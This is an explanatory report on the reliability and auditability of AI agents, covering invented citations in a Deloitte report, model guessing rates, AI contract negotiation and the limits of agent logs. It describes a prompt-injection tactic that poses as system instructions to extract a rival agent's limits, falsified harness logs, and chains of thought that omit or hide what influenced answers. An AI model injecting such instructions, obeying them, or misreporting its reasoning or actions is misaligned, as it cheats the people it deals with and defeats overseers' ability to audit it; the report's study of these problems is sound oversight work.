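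The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, because the report had fallen short of professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. A department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

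Deloitte said the corrections changed none of its findings. That may be true, since much of the work was based on computer code, interviews and internal documents. But if a finding doesn't change when its citation turns out to be invented, the citation was never evidence for it, and readers who trusted the report because of its footnotes had less reason to do so than they thought.

### Mistakes by 2026 models

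Both cases involved models that are now well out of date. The VA tool ran on older OpenAI models, and MyAssist used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models get more facts right, but several of the best still guess when they lack the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions and measures how often each one guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so out of 100 questions it would guess wrongly on about 5 and admit that it didn't know the answer to about 37.

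A newer model may guess more than the one it replaces. The rate of guessing rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon. An organisation that upgrades to a more capable model could therefore get more made-up answers, stated confidently, to questions the model can't answer. These rates come from a test that models take without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. They don't apply directly to agents that write analyses, which usually have documents to consult.

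Models can leave things out even when they have the documents. On the GDP.pdf test, models answer questions about long professional documents, and experts have listed the points a complete answer must contain, about 13 per task on average. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied every point in 33.2% of tasks. This standard is demanding, since a model with the same independent chance of satisfying each point would need to get about 92% of them right to reach that score. But a manager who reads one answer can't tell which point is missing.

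Another test, Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), requires agents to produce reports, spreadsheets and slides from drawings and scans. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 57% of the harder criteria, weighted by importance. The designers chose those criteria to distinguish between strong models, so the score understates the overall quality of the work. Newer versions of a model don't always omit less. On a set of questions about software, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor and was more likely to leave out key facts.

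### Does a citation for every claim solve the problem?

Organisations could require an agent to cite a source for each claim, so that readers can check it. This would have helped with Deloitte's invented books, because anyone who tried the links to those books would have found that they didn't work.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC asked 14 models to write research reports and compared each cited claim with the page it linked to. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicked on a few links would mostly find real, relevant pages and might not check whether they supported the claims.

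Citations became less accurate when the team raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and newer models have since replaced the two tested. Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. Accuracy evidently depends a good deal on the questions and the judge, so an organisation would have to measure it on its own reports.

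Better design can improve citations. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's report-writing agent the original passages instead of another agent's notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no loss in report quality. The change also leaves auditors fewer steps to trace between the report and its sources.

Even with perfect citations, some errors would remain. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that citation checks skip claims with no citation, and that a source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. In the air-conditioning example, "late for 15% of visits" could link correctly to the log. Anna's agent could have cited the tax rules for every sentence without mentioning August 2027.

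Someone also has to read the sources. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, graduate students took about 10 minutes to check one sentence with the relevant material in front of them. At that speed, a report with 200 factual sentences would take about 33 hours to check and cost roughly $1,300 at the $40 an hour assumed earlier for claims reviewers. Huang and colleagues say a single difficult scientific claim can take hours to check.

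The people who check these analyses may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which AI systems challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. This suggests AI can make checking more reliable, but the specialists had several chances to judge the same claims, and a manager reading a new memo will not.

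Faster checking may not keep up with faster writing. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how researchers who use AI can accumulate unchecked work, because better models help with checking but also produce more material, sometimes in fields the researchers don't know well. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) argues that anyone who claims AI has saved time should count the time spent checking and the harm caused by any remaining errors.

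It also offers a simple model of when a sensible reader stops checking. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains a defect, and *q†* the level at which further checking stops being worth the effort. The chance of a defect after checking is then the smaller of *q* and *q†*, or min(*q*, *q†*). If *q†* is 2%, the reader checks a draft with a 10% chance of a defect until that chance falls to 2%. The reader also checks a draft that starts at 5% until it reaches 2%, but this takes less time. Better AI therefore saves the reader time in this range but doesn't make the finished document more reliable. If the draft starts at 1%, the reader doesn't check it.

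The model requires an estimate of the loss a defect would cause, and for an internal memo that loss is easy to underestimate. The manager who reads about the air-conditioning firm is thinking of a $9,000 contract, so a quick look seems enough. The loss grows when other people use the memo for purposes the manager never considered. A company could limit the loss by recording which memo sentences each decision relied on. Staff could then focus their checks on those few sentences and, if one proved wrong, find the other decisions that had relied on it.

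## How do AI agents negotiate small contracts, and can the terms be checked?

The company that dropped its air-conditioning firm could have asked for better terms, but on a $9,000 contract it probably wouldn't have bothered. If a buyer earning $40 an hour spends 12 hours on calls and emails, the negotiation costs $480, which is more than the $450 saved by a 5% discount.

Most large companies face this calculation thousands of times. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, major suppliers are typically 20% of a company's suppliers but receive 80% of its purchasing budget. The company negotiates with them and usually offers the rest, known as tail-end suppliers, standard terms to take or leave. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) reports an estimate by Martin Rand, co-founder of the negotiation software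 company Pactum, that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in inefficient deals of this kind. Rand was selling software to improve such deals, so the figure is best read as a sales estimate.

Software makes smaller contracts worth negotiating, though perhaps not the smallest. Under one of Pactum's 2021 price plans, customers paid $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. Even the minimum $600 fee would have been more than a 5% saving on the air-conditioning contract.

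### From instructions to agreed terms

Before a negotiation, people at the buying company tell Pactum what they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality. They also set limits the software may not cross and decide which terms they would trade for others. They might pay a supplier sooner in return for a discount, or promise 60 days' notice before ending the contract. According to Kahn, the chatbot then asks questions to find out what the supplier prefers, and looks for the deal worth most to the buyer that the supplier will also find satisfactory.

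According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, companies can set different limits for different regions or kinds of purchase, and anything outside those limits goes to staff. Once the two sides agree, the new terms enter the purchasing system, which applies them to later orders and invoices. A bad price therefore costs the company money on every invoice until the contract comes up for renewal.

Some companies still have a person approve the terms AI negotiates. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. Walmart, by contrast, lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

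In 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review described such tools as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. This may not hold for newer agents built on language models, which can answer the same supplier differently on a second run. Procurement Magazine (2026) published an interview promoting Pactum's approach as negotiation "with full auditability, at scale". A complete record of the offers would let an auditor check whether the agent stayed within its limits, but not whether the supplier would have accepted less, because only the supplier knows that.

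### Walmart's early results

Walmart first tried Pactum's chatbot in a three-month pilot in Canada, using it to negotiate for goods and services it uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations* repeats the results from Harvard Business Review. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay. The article mentions both 89 and 100 suppliers, so the 64% could mean 57 agreements or 64.

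Later figures are higher but vary. Rand told Kahn in 2021 that a large customer such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% on each deal. Pactum put Walmart's average saving at 3% in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, while MIT Sloan Management Review gave 7% to 10% the same year. The figures may cover different purchases or define savings differently. None of these accounts describes a comparison group of similar contracts that Walmart left alone, so changes in market prices could explain part of the savings.

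Fox Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that about 75% of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. That could mean Walmart treated them well, or that it conceded more than it had to.

Newer independent evidence mostly concerns adoption. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* surveyed more than 200 technology buyers and executives in 2026 and found that most of their companies were testing or already using agents in technology purchasing. Companies tended to see internal benefits before benefits in their dealings with suppliers. Experiments are more useful for judging the quality of the terms, because the experimenters know what each side could have accepted.

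### Contracts that lose money

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). In their game, a seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The two bargain over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

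The seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*. The buyer's expected profit is 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where *D* is the uncertain demand and E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell, since sales can't exceed the order or the demand. Suppose average demand is 40 and the buyer orders 40 units. It can expect to sell about 36 of them, for about $2,160, and the 40 units cost $1,200 to make. Any payment between those two amounts leaves both sides with a profit, so they are bargaining over how to divide $960.

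As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs using the rules of probability as offers arrive. Players who followed it would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took 2.98 rounds, but they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit.

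The extra rounds matter only if delay makes a deal worth less. If each round of delay cuts a deal's value by 10%, an agreement in round three is worth 81% of the same agreement in round one. Liang and Xu put the loss from delay at 21% to 34% of the possible joint profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. They treat this as a stress test, because a round between two agents takes only seconds. For most purchasing departments, a few more rounds would probably matter much less than the terms.

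Each provider supplied a flagship model, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model. In the main experiment, every model negotiated with a copy of itself, and Liang and Xu found large differences between the tiers.

| Tier | Models | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of possible joint profit | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
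| Mid-tier | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Every agent had instructions to refuse a contract that would lose it money. The two models that don't reason step by step before answering broke this rule most often. One side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. In 79% of the errors, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. In the example above, a buyer that assumed it would sell all 40 units would count on $2,400 in revenue. It might then agree to pay $2,300, expecting to make $100, but lose about $140.

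An earlier experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini can respect a simpler limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, and gave each buyer a budget. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, so the agents should have made no deal. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget most often, 11.8% of the time, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.3%. GPT-4o mini did so only 0.4% of the time. Staying within a budget means comparing two numbers, whereas avoiding a loss in Liang and Xu's game means estimating revenue from uncertain demand. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that respects one kind of limit will respect another.

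Ordinary software can do the harder calculation for the agent and block any contract that fails it. Liang and Xu call this check "non-negotiable" for the baseline models and would accept lighter monitoring of the stronger ones. But when they paired flagship models from different providers, 3 of 1,440 contracts still lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Since the check is so easy to run, there is little reason to skip it for any model. An auditor could also run it on every past contract, while most companies could not check all of their human buyers' work. The result would still depend on the demand forecast being right.

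All nine models are now out of date, and today's best models probably make this mistake rarely. But a company may still choose an older, cheaper model for its smallest contracts because each contract seems unimportant.

### A one-point tilt

A profit check can't detect a contract that is profitable but worse for the buyer than it needed to be. In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer who pays $1,700 for the 40 units still makes a profit. If the seller would have taken $1,600, the buyer has overpaid by $100, but the contract doesn't show it.

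Suppose a company has 2,000 small contracts of $50,000 each, and its agent consistently accepts terms one percentage point worse than necessary. The company loses $500 on each contract, or $1 million in total. Every contract is within its limits, and a manager who approves one at $50,000 has no reason to suspect that $49,500 was possible. The suppliers have no reason to complain because they benefit from the higher price.

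Generous limits may make the tilt worse. Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents to get the lowest price they could. When the budget was at or above the retail price, no agent overspent, but the agents won the smallest discounts, nearly nine percentage points below the largest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer on a tight budget can only agree to low prices. But they also saw agents with large budgets accept a price as soon as it fell within budget. A company that raises its limits so that fewer cases reach staff could therefore pay more, even if its reports show that every purchase stayed within the limits.

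Opening offers are another possible cause. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that first offers strongly predicted final prices, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round number. An agent with such a habit would repeat it in every negotiation, so its mistakes would be correlated and wouldn't average out.

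A company can also bias the terms by changing how the agent bargains. When Liang and Xu replaced conversation with numerical offers alone, the buyer's share of the joint profit rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5 mini. The patience level assigned to the agents, a number in their instructions, affected the split far more than the model's tier did. Commercial systems don't usually include that number, but the result shows how one line of instructions can shift the terms across a whole caseload.

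### Comparing contracts

To find a bias in an agent's terms, a company has to compare many contracts with the ones it would otherwise have signed. The easiest comparison is with last year's prices, but it can mislead. If market prices fall by 4% and the agent gets prices 3% below last year's, it appears to be saving money even though the company is paying about 1% more than the market price.

A randomised test avoids this problem because market changes affect both groups alike. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that the AI company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and might buy, then traded on their behalf without consulting them again. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of the four markets, each person had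 an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and bought for $2.45 less, in markets where the mean price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading cheap belongings, and a professional buyer might have noticed more. Still, they knew the goods well and didn't see a gap of about 13% when they read the deals one at a time.

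A company could do the same with its 2,000 contracts by randomly assigning half the suppliers to its current agent and half to one with a different model or different instructions. Because the contracts are for different things, it would compare each price with a reference price. If the results vary by about 5% for other reasons, chance would typically shift the difference between two groups of 1,000 contracts by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between the agents would be easy to detect.

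The company should count every supplier it assigned to each agent, including those that didn't sign, because looking only at signed deals can mislead it about how well an agent negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. Friendly, sympathetic agents reached agreement more often and did better overall. But in negotiations over several issues that ended in a deal, friendlier agents earned fewer points than colder ones. Forceful agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one.

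An agent could therefore raise an agreement rate such as Walmart's 64% by conceding more, or improve the average discount by driving away difficult suppliers. To avoid rewarding either tactic, the company could count each failed negotiation as a contract on its standard terms, if the supplier would get those terms anyway.

It also needs to put a money value on the whole contract. If the company borrows at 6% a year, 35 extra days to pay $50,000 are worth about $288. If the agent accepted a 1% higher price in return, the company would pay $500 more and lose about $212 overall. Both terms could be within their limits, and a manager who looked only at payment dates would count the deal as a success.

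Comparing two agents shows only which one is better, and both may be biased in the same direction. The company could also give a small random group of contracts to human buyers, but evidence conflicts on how good a baseline they would provide. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents beat trained MBAs. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of people with four models, found that people adapted to the situation while the models made extreme offers regardless of their bargaining position.

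Simulated suppliers offer a firmer standard, because the company sets their lowest acceptable price and can measure how close the agent gets to it. But real suppliers may behave differently, so the result is worth confirming with a randomised test on live contracts.

### When the supplier also uses an agent

A buying agent can get very different terms depending on which model the supplier's agent uses. In Liang and Xu's game, GPT-5.2 as the buyer got 43% of the joint profit against Gemini 3 Pro and 66% against Qwen3-Max. The two sides' choice of provider affected the split about as much as the choice between one provider's flagship and mid-tier models.

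Testing an agent against a copy of itself can therefore be badly misleading. Qwen3-Max captured 91% of the joint profit when it bought from another Qwen3-Max, but 61% when it bought from Gemini 3 Pro. Much of its apparent strength as a buyer in the first test came from how poorly the same model bargains as a seller.

Suppliers can also change models without telling anyone. The buyer might then get worse terms even though its own agent, instructions and limits had stayed the same. A test run before the change wouldn't reveal this, so the buyer would have to keep randomising a small share of its negotiations.

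A supplier's agent may also trick the buyer's agent into revealing its limits. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes Inject+Voss, a successful entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. It sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promising that the answers would stay hidden. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the true limit only in separate software that approves or blocks each offer, so the agent can't reveal it.

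An auditor could find that trick by searching the transcripts, and a court might then have to decide whether the contract binds the buyer. A patient supplier could avoid leaving such evidence if it can rent the model the buyer uses. It could rehearse against that model thousands of times to learn which opening offers lead to the largest concessions. It would then make only ordinary offers in the real negotiation, and nothing in the transcript would look wrong.

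## Can an organisation reconstruct what an agent did, and why?

Most disputes about an agent's decision will start with somebody like the traveller with the broken suitcase, who wants to know why the insurer refused her $180 claim. Good records can show what the agent did with the claim, but they may not show why, because the agent's explanation is only more text from the same model and may not reflect how it reached the decision.

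### What a usable record contains

Each of the five dimensions of auditability that Nian and colleagues define answers a question an auditor would ask about the refusal.

Action recoverability means that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. If the log shows that the agent searched past claims but leaves out the search terms and results, the auditor can't reconstruct the search. Lifecycle coverage means that the log also includes the circumstances of an action. Suppose the agent first tried to pay the $180, a fraud rule blocked the payment, and the agent then wrote a refusal. If the log contains only the refusal, the decision looks like an ordinary judgment about wear and tear.

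Policy checkability is whether the record is enough to decide if the agent followed a stated rule. Responsibility attribution means identifying who or what caused the action, which may require tracing it from the claims manager's instructions through several agents to another company's image-recognition tool.

Evidence integrity concerns whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed, and the other four depend on it. The weakest logs have no protection. Append-only logs don't let anyone delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The strongest logs also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

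One missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every refusal before the agent sends the letter. The log stores the claim number, the letter, the time and forty other details, but it has no field for the approval. An auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied, because somebody may have approved the refusal without the software recording it.

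Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. If the insurer refuses 200,000 claims a year, it can't verify that the agent followed the approval rule for any of them, and adding the field helps only with later claims.

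### What good records cost

Nian and colleagues base their warning about common agent software partly on an automated scan of six open-source projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned functions that accept whatever the model writes without checking it. The researchers argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the findings don't measure auditability, because how secure software is doesn't determine how much it logs.

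There is better evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools, checks each tool call against the organisation's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry to a log. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. If the insurer's agent made ten tool calls on each of two million claims a year, the checks would add about 46 hours of computer time.

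Blocking calls may be a greater burden than recording them. Aegis also stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would stop 240,000 of the insurer's 20 million. An insurer that wanted only the record could log every call and block none. It would still have to pay for storage and protect the customer data in the logs, neither of which is included in the 8.3 milliseconds.

If the logs are missing, an auditor can sometimes still work out which agent wrote a passage. One method, which the organisation must have installed beforehand, slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the testers removed every agent identifier, its score fell to between 21% and 24%, though other methods scored 4% at best. The method can't show whether anyone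 approved the refusal.

### One month of emails

An auditor also has to consider who wrote the record. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the invented example of a firm that states "a person approves every external email" from its agent. Nobody can check this because it doesn't name a policy, a period or any records. Zhao would call a claim auditable only if it specifies, before anyone examines the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

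Zhao narrows the firm's claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment in advance through an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions. The auditor has three logs: the agent's own log, the server's list of permissions, and the delivery record of the mail gateway, which all outgoing email passes through.

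All three logs match for March 4. The server recorded a permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later, so that email complied.

On March 6, the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the send in the chat window, but under the policy a click there doesn't count as permission. The server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission either. One violation is enough for a verdict of *contradicted* on the firm's claim.

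Without the press email, the verdict would have been *undecidable*. The server lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its storage, and the agent sent an email during that hour, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed. The gateway also delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. People may use the same account, so the auditor doesn't know who sent the extra one.

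To reach a verdict of *supported*, the auditor would have to match every delivery to a permission and have evidence that the agent couldn't have sent anything by another route. Disproving such a claim is therefore much easier than confirming it.

### Why a signed log can be incomplete

The agent's log in Zhao's case was signed and hash-chained, and it passed verification. It may still have lacked an email, because a hash chain protects only entries that the software has already written.

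Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of the month. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

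Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, the only record of what the agent did came from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain's check.

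Software can also lose log entries when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 logs had such gaps, though they were much rarer elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues judged that 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

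Even careful readers miss many alterations to an agent's log. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, a panel of human readers noticed 37% of the changes, and the AI model best at telling altered logs from clean ones noticed 49%. Comparing each log with a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model worked far better. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. All the tasks were in software development, but the method should work for any agent whose messages pass through a point that somebody else controls.

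An insurer already has some records of this kind. Its bank records every payment, its mail system records every letter, and the model provider may keep copies of the calls it receives. In the *Hearsay* tests, the provider's copies matched the ledger exactly. Refusals leave less outside evidence than payments because no money moves. If the agent closes a claim without sending a letter, the model provider may hold the only outside record. To catch such cases, the insurer could compare its list of incoming claims with its payments and letters each week.

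### Running the claim again

Some software can play back a stored run without calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves each response from the model and its tools, then returns the saved response when the software makes the same request during playback. Each playback of the traveller's claim would therefore end in refusal. Playback can reveal that the software misread the model's answer, perhaps by turning "ask for a clearer photograph" into a refusal, but it can't show whether the model would give the same answer again. It also depends on a complete record. One of the conditions listed in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) is that the record must include every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run.

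A replay, by contrast, runs the model again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, says that "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment". The new answer may differ from the original for several reasons, and an organisation needs different kinds of records to tell them apart.

| Why the answer may change | How to test for it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks its words partly at random | Run the claim many times under the same conditions | The full prompt, the files and the settings the software actually sent |
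| Computers round numbers, and the order of the additions can vary | Turn the randomness off and see whether answers still vary | Those settings and, for a model the insurer runs itself, the hardware and software versions |
| The vendor has updated the model | Compare today's answers on a fixed set of claims with earlier ones | The model version, and regular runs of the same claims |
| The tools return different data | Supply the original tool results again | Every request to a tool and everything it returned |
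| The vendor has retired the model | Nobody can, unless the insurer has its own copy | The complete original run |

The second row can matter because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of a computer's result. When two words are almost equally likely, that digit can decide which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Khatchadourian (2026), of IBM, notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, doesn't guarantee the same answer.

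Logs can be wrong about both an agent's settings and its decisions. Khatchadourian's logs for Anthropic's models recorded the temperature, which controls randomness, as zero, but the software had never sent that setting. Worse, when the software couldn't find a valid answer in the model's reply, it filled in a default, such as "investigate", and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own answers. An auditor could have mistaken a default for the model's decision.

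A single replay is weak evidence, whether or not it matches the original decision. If the agent would refuse the suitcase claim 90% of the time, a replay would match the original decision 82% of the time, counting both refusals and approvals. Khatchadourian calculates that three runs of such an agent would all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43%. So if a replay approves the claim, the vendor may have changed the model, or the traveller may have been unlucky the first time. The insurer can distinguish these explanations only if it knows how often the old version refused such claims, so it needs the regular runs.

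In practice, few people seem to keep all of this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that trade shares and other assets. It recommends recording five things so that a trade can be reconstructed: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. Trading firms may keep more than researchers do.

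### The same decision by another route

In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for *DFAH-Bench* (2026). Each model ran three times on 100 invented cases, half about suspicious transactions and half about faulty financial data. For each case, he calculated the share of runs that gave the most common result.

The decisions agreed 95% of the time for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The full sequences of tool calls, including the agents' requests and the results, agreed 52% and 45% of the time. When all three decisions matched, the sequences still differed in about two-thirds of cases.

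Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded note to a supervisor, but others change the evidence the agent finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order in all three runs and passed the problem to a person each time. But in one run it used different search terms and found no history, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

The insurer therefore can't use replays to show that the agent followed its procedures, and must rely on the original record. If the procedures require the agent to open the photograph, three replays in which it does so and refuses the claim don't prove that it opened the photograph in the original run.

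Agreement between runs also does not show that the records are complete. In a further test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 perfectly consistent runs. The runs still looked perfectly consistent afterwards, because every record had lost the same entry. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions, and a comparison with a second record caught all 48.

### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

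The refusal letter might say that scuffing around the wheel indicates gradual wear. The agent may also have produced a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Either could leave out the deciding factor.

To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers first put hints in prompts that pointed to a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises such experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had influenced it. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. These experiments show that an explanation can omit a cause, but not that the reasons it does give are false. The models tested are also now old.

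Newer models still do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a range of tests, some of which add a hint or make another controlled change. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change affected the answer. Judging this was harder for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the newer model's chains of thought were shorter and sometimes almost empty.

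Most, but not all, of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. On one set of health questions, which apparently tested the influence of a patient's own opinion, the added information shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An insurer would have the same worry if a claimant wrote "I know this is covered" and the agent approved the claim citing only the photograph. However, GPT-6 Astra's final answers in the same health test acknowledged the added information more often than its predecessor's did. The explanation a customer receives may therefore sometimes reveal more about what influenced a decision than the agent's reasoning does.

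*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two ways a chain of thought can mislead besides rationalisation after the event. The model may need to write something to compute its answer, although the words don't describe the computation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers use planted hints to test for rationalisation. To test for the other two problems, they alter or paraphrase the chain of thought and see whether the model's performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published some relevant tests, but none had reported a full set.

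An insurer may not be able to run those tests itself, because developers have reasons to keep the raw chain of thought private. One reason is that competitors could train their own models on it.

### How useful are explanations anyway?

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone predict what the agent will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer on a case that differed in only one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases, mostly drawn from real datasets on health, work and income.

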